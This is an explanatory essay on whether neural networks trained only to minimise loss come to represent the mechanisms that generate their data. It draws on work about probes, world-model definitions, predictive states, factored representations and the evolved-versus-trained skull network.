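# Whether Training a Neural Network Only to Minimise a Loss Makes It Represent the Mechanisms Behind Its Data

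## What it would mean for a network to represent a mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Training usually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the error of the network's outputs. Researchers disagree about what the network comes to represent as a result. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, ask whether networks capture the causal processes that generated their data or only exploit surface correlations. The difference matters most when circumstances change, because a pattern that held throughout the training examples may not hold outside them.

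### A counter on a line

A very small system can illustrate the question. A counter starts at 1 on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. At each turn it moves one step left, stays where it is, or moves one step right, but it cannot go left from 1 or right from 5. A network receives the list of moves so far, but never the position, and must give the legal next moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this line as one of their test systems in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They draw each move at random from the legal ones and train networks to predict the next move. This is nearly the same task, because the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability and illegal moves none.

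The *mechanism* behind some data is the set of parts, states and rules that produces them. Here it consists of the counter, its five possible positions, and the rule for how each move changes the position. The position is a *latent variable*, a quantity that helps to produce the data but does not appear in them. For a photographed scene, the latent variables would include the lighting and the objects' position, velocity and colour (examples from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*).

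### What training adjusts and what it leaves alone

A network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then usually applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. A layer's activity is the set of numbers it produces for a given input, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. For the counter, the last layer would produce three numbers between 0 and 1, one each for left, stay and right, with 1 meaning "legal" and 0 meaning "illegal".

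The loss measures how far those outputs are from the correct values. One common choice, mean-squared error, squares the difference between each output and its correct value, then averages the squares over all the examples. If the counter is at 5 and the network gives 0.2 for "right", the squared error for that output is 0.04. Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeating two steps many times. It calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, then shifts all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss.

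The hidden layers affect the loss only through the outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses how much hidden activity can vary without changing the outputs, using about the simplest network that has a hidden layer. A first matrix of weights, W₁, turns the input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and a second, W₂, turns h into the output W₂W₁x. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden activity changes from h to Qh. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, so the loss does too. Hidden activity can also vary in other ways. For a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, the paper gives weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activity of the items forms the shape of an elephant.

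Their result concerns which solutions exist, regardless of how they are found, and training may well favour some over others. For example, Braun and colleagues show that among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data alone determine which items have similar hidden activity. An extra constraint on the weights can therefore determine much of what the loss leaves open.

### Two networks with low loss

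For the counter, a mixing matrix would change only how the hidden activity encodes the position. The activity might encode it as one number that grows from 1 to 5, as five units with one active at a time, or as some scramble of these. Networks that encode the position in different ways differ less from each other than from a network that does not encode it at all.

Suppose one network adds one for every move right, subtracts one for every move left, and compares the total with the positions of the two ends of the line. Its answers are correct for sequences of any length.

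Another network has stored patterns of recent moves together with the moves that were legal after them. Some of these patterns are always reliable. Four rights in a row always end at 5, because the line is only four steps long. Three rights and then a left end at either 3 or 4, and since all three moves are legal from both, the pattern gives the right answer without determining the position. Suppose the stored patterns cover the last fifty moves and together amount to the rule that the furthest points left and right in that stretch are the ends of the line. On long random sequences, this rule gives the complete list of legal moves correctly nearly 98 per cent of the time. It fails when the counter has stayed in one part of the line. For example, if the counter has only moved between 3 and 4 for the last fifty moves, the rule treats the line as two positions long and excludes moves that are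 legal.

A *heuristic* is a rule that gives right answers on a limited set of cases without following the mechanism. Real networks learn heuristics. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Rulers and malignant lesions tended to occur together in its training photographs.

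A low error also proves less when the measure is easy to score well on. A network that ignored the previous moves and called every next move legal would still get about 90 per cent of its individual judgements right, because a counter moving at random spends only four turns in thirteen at the ends, where one move is illegal. Every network that Vafa and colleagues trained on the five-position line ranked a legal move first 100 per cent of the time, but a network that always predicted staying put would get the same score, because staying put is always legal.

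*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker case, using a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is into a full column. With a grid a thousand rows high, a model that gives all seven columns equal probability on every turn predicts a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states, although it contains no information about the board. However, the paper also proves that if a model's predictions of the valid next moves are exactly right after every possible sequence, then it has recovered all the valid continuations from every state. Near-perfect prediction does not guarantee this, because states can differ in ways that take several moves to show. Positions 2 and 3 on the line, for example, allow the same moves, and their legal moves differ only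 after a further step to the left.

Engineers guard against rote learning by holding back some examples as test data. A network that does well on these has *generalised*, while one that had only memorised its training examples would fail. Low training loss does not distinguish the two. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks fitted completely random labels, which they could do only by memorising individual examples, while networks of the same kind generalised well from real labels. Test data are also limited when they come from the same source as the training data, and would catch the fifty-move rule on only about two cases in a hundred.

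When several solutions fit the data, the one a learner reaches depends on its *inductive bias*, the kinds of solution it tends towards when extrapolating from limited examples. Every learner has such a bias, but it is uncertain whether a given network's bias favours the counter's position or patterns of moves.

### Readable, used, relied on

Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that AI researchers use "representation" for the pattern of activity that an input produces, while philosophers of science use it for something that stands in a relation to a target, as a scale model does to a bridge. Every network has representations in the AI researchers' sense, but how they relate to the mechanism behind the data is an open question. Claims about this relation come in three strengths. The weakest is that an outside observer can read the mechanism's variables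 from the network's activity. A stronger claim is that the network uses those variables to produce its output. The strongest is that it uses them when it learns a new task.

To find out whether the counter's position can be read from the network's hidden activity, researchers run the network on many sequences of moves, record the activity each time, and train a small separate model, called a *probe*, to predict the position from it. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activity. If it gives the right position on new sequences, the activity contains that information in an accessible form. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could work out the position itself from activity that only recorded the moves. Even a linear probe can mislead, because a hidden layer has so many units that some weighted sum may well match a feature of the world even though the later layers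 don't use it (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*).

An *intervention* tests whether a network uses the information its hidden activity encodes. The researcher changes that activity while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as it would under the supposed mechanism. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of one unit followed the sentiment of the review. Holding that unit at zero made the network generate negative text, and holding it at one made it generate positive text. Another kind of intervention inserts activity from a different input. On the line, one could take the activity from a run that ended at 3 and insert it into a run that ended at 5. If the activity encodes the position and the later layers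 use it, "right" should change from illegal to legal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) generalises the idea into an account of what it takes for a network to implement a computation. The network's activity must translate into the computation's variables in such a way that intervening on the activity has the same effects as the matching intervention on the variables.

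Some philosophers think that, to count as a representation, activity must do more than carry information that the network uses. Harding's 2023 criteria also require that the activity be able to misrepresent, so that errors in the encoded position would explain the network's failures, just as correct encoding explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third requirement as unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation.

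Testing whether a network relies on a mechanism in new tasks requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose someone paints positions 1 and 4 red and the others blue, then trains the network further on a handful of sequences labelled with the colour where the counter ends up. A network that relies on position will give the same colour to any two sequences that end in the same place, even if they weren't among the new examples. A network that relies on the legal moves will tend to group positions 2, 3 and 4 together, and get 4 wrong. Vafa and colleagues used this principle in a test called the inductive-bias probe, and their networks did worse on it as the line grew from two positions to five. Their example of success is Newton's mechanics, which applied to problems far beyond the orbits that Kepler had already described accurately.

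### Definitions of a world model

Much of this research uses the term "world models", which has no settled meaning. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) identifies at least six kinds of research object now called world models, including video predictors and synthetic data generators. Even definitions that concern what a trained network has learned set quite different requirements.

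Li and colleagues say a network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a weighted sum, maps its activity to a simplified description of the state of the world. Accurate prediction is not enough, because a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly and they see no point in calling it a model of the game. To exclude trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts it directly from the input, "emergent" only if none extracts it from the output, and "causal" if it determines at least some aspect of what the network produces.

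The counter shows why the condition on inputs is necessary. Its position always equals one plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, which is already a weighted sum of the input. A linear probe would succeed on the raw list of moves, so its success on a hidden layer would be weak evidence that training had achieved anything. The counter does meet the condition on outputs, since positions 2, 3 and 4 all require the same answer. Li and colleagues also accept approximate matches, so a network that combines a partial world model with heuristics can qualify, and they think many networks may be like that.

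In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use "world model" as it is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting in an environment. They define it as an approximation, with bounded error, of the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A network whose activity encoded only "the counter is at 3" would not meet this definition. It would also have to contain the information that "right" leads to 4 and "left" to 2. The definition does not specify where in the network this information must be, and Richens and colleagues reconstruct the transition function from an agent's choices, without examining its activity.

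Klindt and colleagues instead set a strict condition on form. They count a representation as a world model only if it recovers the latent variables linearly, up to symmetries such as a rotation. A representation that scrambles an object's position with its colour fails, even if it serves a narrow task well. For the counter, the activity would have to change in equal steps from one end of the line to the other. The definition does not require any later layer to use the representation.

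Mitchell reports a scale of world models, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a moving mechanical model of the solar system) to a full simulator. Li and colleagues describe their definition as the map type, while the one that Richens and colleagues use requires moving parts. A network could meet the first definition but not the second, so saying only that it "has a world model" leaves unclear which kind it has.

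One view is that a network trained to predict well enough on varied enough data will learn the mechanism behind the data. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as holding this view about language models. An opposing view is that a network can produce excellent outputs even when its internals are disordered, with its competence spread over what Freeborn calls "locally reliable fragments". A third view is that the answer depends on the data, the network and the training objective together. Klindt and colleagues put this in terms of identifiability, the property that the data and objective determine the latent variables. They describe identifiability as always a joint statement about the world and the learner.

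## The view that low loss leads to the mechanism

Some researchers think that a network can predict well enough only by representing whatever produced its data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote Ilya Sutskever's version from a 2023 podcast: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. A token is the unit that a language model predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Shai and colleagues call this intuition natural but not formal. Several arguments try to justify it more rigorously, and they differ considerably in what they assume and how much they establish.

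### The shortest description

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define structure as compressibility, meaning that a system has structure if the process behind the observations can be described in fewer bits than the observations themselves. For example, a pendulum's positions over an hour would fill a long table, but one equation and the starting conditions reproduce them all. Data from a world with such regularities contain them too, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks generalise to the extent that they learn or approximate this structure.

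A mechanism can be much shorter to describe than a list of the sequences it produces. The counter on its line of five positions has 14,411 legal sequences of ten moves, and each further move multiplies the number by about 2.7. The starting position, the two ends and the rule for moving fit in a line or two, however long the sequences become. If training favours functions with short descriptions, it should favour one that tracks the counter over one that stores a table of sequences.

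However, some heuristics are short too. The rule based on the last fifty moves takes no more space to state than the counter. It is a worse description only because it sometimes fails, so a full account of the data would have to include corrections. More data require more corrections, and eventually the mechanism gives the shorter description. A small training set may require too few corrections to give the mechanism this advantage.

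Whether training favours simple functions is an empirical question about inductive bias. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies, including one by Rende and colleagues from 2024, when discussing the idea that networks learn simple concepts before complex ones. A network could learn in that order and still not end up with the simplest function that fits the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", but they point to small networks trained on arithmetic as cases where training produced a genuine algorithm.

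### Many tasks, few solutions

A related argument relies on the number of tasks. Each task rules out representations that merge cases it needs to keep apart. A network that only has to give the legal moves on the line can represent positions 2, 3 and 4 identically. If it must also give the painted colours, it has to separate 4 from 2 and 3. If it must also say whether the position is odd or even, it has to separate 2 from 3, so no two positions can share a representation.

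Richens and colleagues suggest that an implicit world model could explain why large models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. A model would need one to do well on a variety of training tasks, and it would then support other tasks too. The hypothesis that large models' representations converge as the models improve rests on similar reasoning.

The tasks require a network to make a set of distinctions, but not to arrange the five positions in a line. It could still work out colour and parity separately, with no shared steps.

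### Success without a miracle

In the philosophy of science, Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument holds that if scientific theories were far from the truth, their accurate predictions of new phenomena would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks. A trained network is like a theory, they argue, because it condenses past data into something that yields predictions about new data. If its representations and computations corresponded to nothing in the world, its success on new cases would be a miracle. They conclude that there is good reason to think its representations correspond to real entities, and to treat the explanation implicit in the network as a guide to how the task works.

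*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) sets out Rowbottom and co-authors' probabilistic version of the argument. A network that matches its target is likely to succeed and one that does not is unlikely to, so a network that succeeds probably matches its target. This inference alone ignores base rates. If only one network in a thousand matched its target, and 90 per cent of those succeeded, against 5 per cent of the rest, then fewer than 2 per cent of the successful networks would match. The probabilistic version therefore also takes into account how often networks succeed. If half of all networks succeed and the two success rates stay the same, then just over half of all networks must match their targets, and so do about 95 per cent of the successful ones.

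The conclusion depends on that 5 per cent chance of succeeding without matching. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes two ways a model can do this. It may have captured a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or exploited an accidental regularity in its training data. Tests on data from the same source may not distinguish either case from knowledge of the causal structure. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which two models compute exactly the same outputs but only one has an internal structure like the phenomenon's. Both models succeed equally, so their success is no evidence of which one has that structure.

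Pizzochero and Ratti object instead that networks rarely make the kind of prediction the argument needs. Philosophers contrast prediction with accommodation, where someone builds a theory to fit evidence that is already known. The confirmation that the Sun bends starlight, for example, was impressive because nobody had tuned general relativity to produce that result.

Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect breast-cancer metastases in tissue images from a Dutch hospital, then tested it on images from a second hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. It scored 0.98 on new slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on slides from the second, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used the network's representations to measure the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from each of the second hospital's images to the ten most similar training images. The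 median distance was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. Distances were also low for ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, on proteins that entered the database about five years after its training data ended. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that networks succeed mostly on new cases that resemble old ones, so training explains their success and there is no miracle to explain.

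However, a network that tracked the counter's position perfectly could give every sequence ending at 3 the same activity, including sequences far longer than any in its training data. Their distance from the training examples would then be zero, which Pizzochero and Ratti treat as the extreme of pure accommodation, even though the network had learned the mechanism. They do accept that correct answers on the other hospital's slides provide a kind of evidence that correct answers on the first hospital's slides don't. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining would have failed on the other hospital's slides.

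### Agents that reach many goals

Richens and colleagues replace the appeal to miracles with a proof that an agent which can achieve enough different goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to. They are answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one.

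The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent observes completely, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of them. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent follows a fixed policy without randomness. It need not be perfect, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

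Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action leads to a particular state half of the time, and the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals at a failure rate (δ) of 0.1, the estimate of that probability is within about 0.07 of the true value. If the agent could handle 1,001 sub-goals, the estimate would be within about 0.03 even at a failure rate of 0.5.

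The proof finds the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, on a slippery version of the line, an attempted step right from 3 works only some of the time. The agent can aim for at most 60 successes in 100 attempts or for more than 60, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. Repeating this with different thresholds shows where its choice switches, and therefore roughly how often the step works.

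The result requires competence at longer goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Succeeding at every goal seems less important in practice. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly observed and stochastic settings, and to less general agents.

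The theorem is about information that the agent's policy contains. It does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, as Richens and colleagues state. The model may also be missing rare transitions, and its transition probabilities usually do not show which of two features of the environment affects the other if they change together. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must learn causal structure if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Adapting to such changes requires more of the agent than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

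Many of the networks in this debate only make predictions and have no goals. A network trained to predict one token at a time resembles the short-sighted agents that the theorem exempts. But predicting a long sequence well requires information about much more than the next token.

### What the best predictor has to keep track of

The most exact form of the argument uses hidden Markov models. These describe a system that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, the system emits a token and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. One example from Shai and colleagues has three states and repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit". An observer sees the tokens but does not know where in the cycle they began.

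The observer's best strategy is to keep a probability for each hidden state and to revise these probabilities after every token. Let η be the row of current probabilities, and let Tₓ be a matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting token x while moving from one particular state to another. After token x, the new row is

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ).

Suppose the observer has received 0 and then 1. Only one point in the cycle fits, so the random bit must come next. If the observer has instead received 1 and then 0, two points in the cycle are equally likely, one about to produce 0 and the other about to produce 1. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an observer interested only in that token could treat the two histories as the same. Now suppose the next token is 0 in both cases. After 0, 1, 0 the following token is certain to be 0, while after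 1, 0, 0 it is certain to be 1, and an observer that had kept only the even odds could not tell which to expect.

A loss that scores one token at a time still favours keeping information about the distant future, because that information will affect some later prediction. The *predictive state* of a history is all the information in it that helps to predict the future, and nothing more. Two histories have the same predictive state if every possible future has the same probability after each of them. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) uses an older name, causal states, for the classes of histories that share a predictive state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states predict as well as anything can, store the least information of all states that do so, and are unique.

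In a hidden Markov model with no redundant states, the row of probabilities η is one way to write the predictive state. For the counter, the predictive state is the position, because the starting point is fixed and each of the five positions has a different future. Shai and colleagues note that in games such as tic-tac-toe and chess, the predictive state corresponds to the state of the board. In these cases, an optimal predictor must track exactly what a person would call the state of the world.

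A recurrent network passes a single set of activations from each token to the next, and theory implies that these activations must contain the predictive state for the network to predict optimally. Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, can access all the earlier tokens at every step. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious", and they tested it by experiment.

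Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The probabilities of the three hidden states, given the tokens so far, add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories form a fractal. They recorded the network's residual stream, the running total of activity that each layer reads and adds to, and trained a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from its 64 numbers. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually over training. When they shuffled which point went with which history, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

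Shai and colleagues used another process to test whether networks keep information they don't need for predicting the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 distinct rows of probabilities, many of which give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between these rows (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, the geometry appeared only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

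These experiments show what a probe can read, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks update their probabilities by the formula above. None of the processes had more than five hidden states. Low loss alone does not explain why the networks lay out the predictive states linearly. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the two-bit task perfectly without a linear layout, so something about training must favour it.

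### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Most mechanisms have several parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks separate the parts when nothing in the tokens marks them. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side. A single quantum bit can generate a Bloch Walk, but no finite hidden Markov model can. At each step, each Mess3 process emitted one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols had its own token, which made 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The network received only the token's number.

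The predictive state here has two natural representations. A joint representation covers every combination of the five processes' states. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so the joint representation has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, of which 242 can vary because the entries must sum to one. A factored representation has a separate record for each process, with two dimensions that can vary, for a total of 10. The factored representation loses no information as long as the processes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that an observer who has the latest token can update each process's record without using the others.

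The networks ended up with the factored representation. Shai and colleagues (2026) counted the dimensions needed to cover 95 per cent of the variation in activity. The joint representation would need 135 and the factored one 10. The count began at around 100, fell below the factored prediction early in training, and then settled at 11. The directions in which activity varied with each process were also close to perpendicular to those for the others. The five sets of directions took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together.

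The networks in the main experiment were only 120 units wide, too narrow for a full joint representation, so their results alone would be little evidence that training favours a factored one. Transformers 480 units wide had ample room for a joint representation but still used close to the number of dimensions a factored one needs. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less sharply. A simple recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions when it was 32 units wide and about 16 when it was 64.

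Shai and colleagues (2026) then made the processes depend on each other. In one version, they arranged the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the symbols of those before it. The tokens still contained everything an observer needed to update each record separately, and the network again used about 10 dimensions.

In another version they replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which does break conditional independence. If a token looks implausible for one process, it is probably noise, and the observer should then disregard what it suggests about the other four as well. The records become linked, so keeping them separate makes predictions worse. At every noise level up to 50 per cent, activity first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. It stayed close to 10 with up to 5 per cent noise. With 10 per cent or more, it gradually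 spread into further dimensions but still ended up resembling the factored representation more than the joint one.

The preprint presents this as an inductive bias towards factoring, strong enough to persist even when it reduces accuracy. The abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version of *Transformers learn factored representations* does not mention an inductive bias, and says that when noise or dependencies break the structure, models gradually expand their dimensions to recover accuracy. The more cautious wording seems right. Tracking the five processes separately may remove most of the error first, leaving a smaller part that comes from the links between them. A network could then pass through a factored stage on the way to lower loss without any bias towards factoring. The wide transformers trained on independent processes are stronger evidence for the optimistic view. They were wide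 enough for either representation, and both allowed perfect prediction, but they learned the one that matched the hidden parts.

### Different mechanisms behind the same data

Even a perfect predictor cannot distinguish mechanisms that produce the same data. Suppose two machines each move a pointer along the five-position line, choosing at random among the legal moves. The first has no memory except the pointer, which it reads before every move. The second works out its position from a log of its past moves and uses the pointer only as a display. Both produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, so they have the same five predictive states, and a network trained on the moves cannot learn which machine made them. But if someone pushes the pointer from 3 to 5, the first machine cannot move right next, while the second will choose its next move as if the pointer were still at 3.

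Shai and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* distinguishes a predictor's effective states, which are classes of histories, from the hidden states of a general hidden Markov model, which are not.

Shai and colleagues (2024) reply that every process still has one canonical minimal description, in terms of the probabilities it gives to all possible futures, and that they expect transformers to learn it. Whatever this description omits makes no difference to any token the network will have to predict. *What Is a Macrostate?* even says that the minimal model represents the "causal architecture" of the process. Such a description is enough to predict the same machine running undisturbed, but not what will happen if someone pushes the pointer, because the two machines share a causal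 architecture in this sense and respond differently to the push.

Low loss also does not guarantee a minimal description. An optimal predictor must keep apart histories that have different futures, but it does not have to merge histories that have the same one. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* states the theorem that causal states predict as well as complete histories do, so a network that stored complete histories could also reach the lowest possible loss. Defenders therefore have to assume that training favours economical solutions, which brings back the simplicity argument. The networks that settled at 11 dimensions support this assumption for small transformers and artificial processes.

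It is harder to say how far the argument extends to large models. The theorems describe optimal prediction, but a model can miss a distinction that affects one token in a million with almost no increase in loss. Shai and colleagues (2024) also expect the predictive states of natural language to need more dimensions than a residual stream has. A language model could then represent them only in compressed form, and it is still unclear what the compression would preserve.

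Defenders can also answer the example of the two machines by widening the data. If people sometimes push the pointer and the sequences record each push, the machines produce different sequences, and an optimal predictor has to represent the difference. The 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt supports this reply, since it shows that success across many changes to the environment requires causal knowledge. But on this narrower claim, low loss leads to the mechanism only when the training data include situations in which rival mechanisms would behave differently.

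## The view that low loss can hide disordered internals

Two networks that give the same output for every input will have the same loss on any training data, however varied, even if their internals differ. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare an orderly network with a disordered one that was trained by gradient descent and gives nearly identical outputs. The paper uses "representational optimism" to mean the assumption that better performance must mean better internal representations.

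Braun and colleagues had already shown that strange solutions exist, such as one whose hidden activity is shaped like an elephant. Kumar and colleagues further claim that ordinary training produces disordered solutions without anyone steering it towards them.

### One skull, two networks

Both networks draw a picture one pixel at a time. They take a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and output the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running a network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. Colouring each pixel by the activity of one hidden unit shows what that unit computes, so researchers can inspect these networks more fully than most.

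The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and chose one or more as parents. The site produced the next 15 by randomly changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding a unit or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 9,758 published pictures. One of the best-known pictures bred on the site is a skull.

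Networks bred in this way have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing its computation, adding units that pass a value along wherever a connection had skipped a layer. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the colours of all 65,536 pixels, which produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

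In this experiment, the mechanism behind the data is known exactly because the evolved network produced the picture. The second network could have used the same mechanism, since with the evolved weights it would have reproduced the picture perfectly.

### What the units and weights show

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. A network can do this with one unit that applies a bell-shaped function to the horizontal coordinate. The unit gives the same value at 0.5 and −0.5, so later units that depend on the coordinate only through this unit use the same weights for both sides. Different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns.

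The trained network has far more distinct patterns, many of them fine-grained and unlike any part of a skull. The two sides do not match until the output layer, after 12 layers of processing.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. Most changes leave a recognisable, roughly symmetrical skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that don't match any feature of a skull, and almost always breaks the symmetry. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, one weight only swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained copy, the weights that change the apple's size also change the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose their printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but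 also published the full set.

### The hypothesis and its expected costs

Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because a single concept, such as the shape shared by both sides of the skull, is split into separate pieces. It is entangled because unrelated concepts, such as the apple's size and its stem, interfere with each other. A *unified factored representation* represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. They hypothesise that conventional gradient descent tends towards fractured entangled representations, and that large models may have them too. As possible signs of this, they cite language models that handle the same task differently in different contexts.

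*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms, as two representations that agree on all the observed data but disagree under intervention. This resembles the example of the two machines with pointers, except that the difference is inside the network instead of in the world.

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before any image looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent instead fitted the network to the finished picture from the start. They suspect that something similar happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic in general may develop a separate version just for calculus.

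They expect three costs:

- **Generalisation** suffers because a network that has missed a regularity cannot apply it to new cases.
- **Creativity** suffers because small variations on what the network has learned produce broken skulls instead of new ones.
- **Continual learning**, which means learning new things without losing old ones, becomes expensive because each adjustment disturbs something unrelated.

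They concede that more data might eventually unify the fragments, but they expect the damage to be worst in new science and new art, which always start with few examples.

The experiment did not directly measure any of these disadvantages. Varying a weight shows which pictures are close to the skull, and a network whose nearby pictures are also good skulls would plausibly learn a second skull faster. Training both networks on a second skull would test this.

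### An older worry: shortcuts

The idea that good scores can hide the wrong solution is older than this work. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term *shortcut learning* for learning heuristics like the one that linked rulers to malignant skin lesions. In their best-known example, from 2018, they made images with the outline of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to classify these images by texture and call the cat an elephant. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things have cat fur, so a network can reach a low loss by using either shape or texture.

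The right new image will expose a shortcut. The skull is a harder case because the trained network makes no errors to find. Kumar and colleagues treat shortcuts as evidence for their hypothesis, but a network could take a shortcut and still be neatly organised inside. For example, it could recognise cats by their texture and have a unified, factored representation of texture, even though texture is the wrong thing to rely on.

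### How much one picture can show

A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture stands for a model's entire behaviour, not one of its outputs, and that every unit is visible because the network is small. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment in *Are UFOs Real?* and found the same disorder, but they also got more regular units by adding a term to the loss.

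The more serious problem is that one picture contains so little information. A single picture of a skull does not show that the mouth can open while the eyes stay still. The evolved network's ancestors produced many different pictures on the way to the skull, but its trained counterpart was trained on only the last one and, unsurprisingly, has no weight for the mouth. Symmetry is visible in the picture itself, yet the trained network did not use it. Its failure on symmetry is much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than its failure on the mouth.

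Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. It might start to treat skulls as symmetrical, or it might only accumulate more fragments as its loss falls. They leave the experiment to future work. They also argue that compression alone is not the goal, since the shortest description of one skull might have no separate control for winking. If so, the simplicity argument for mechanisms has a gap, because even if training did favour short descriptions, that would not guarantee a factored representation.

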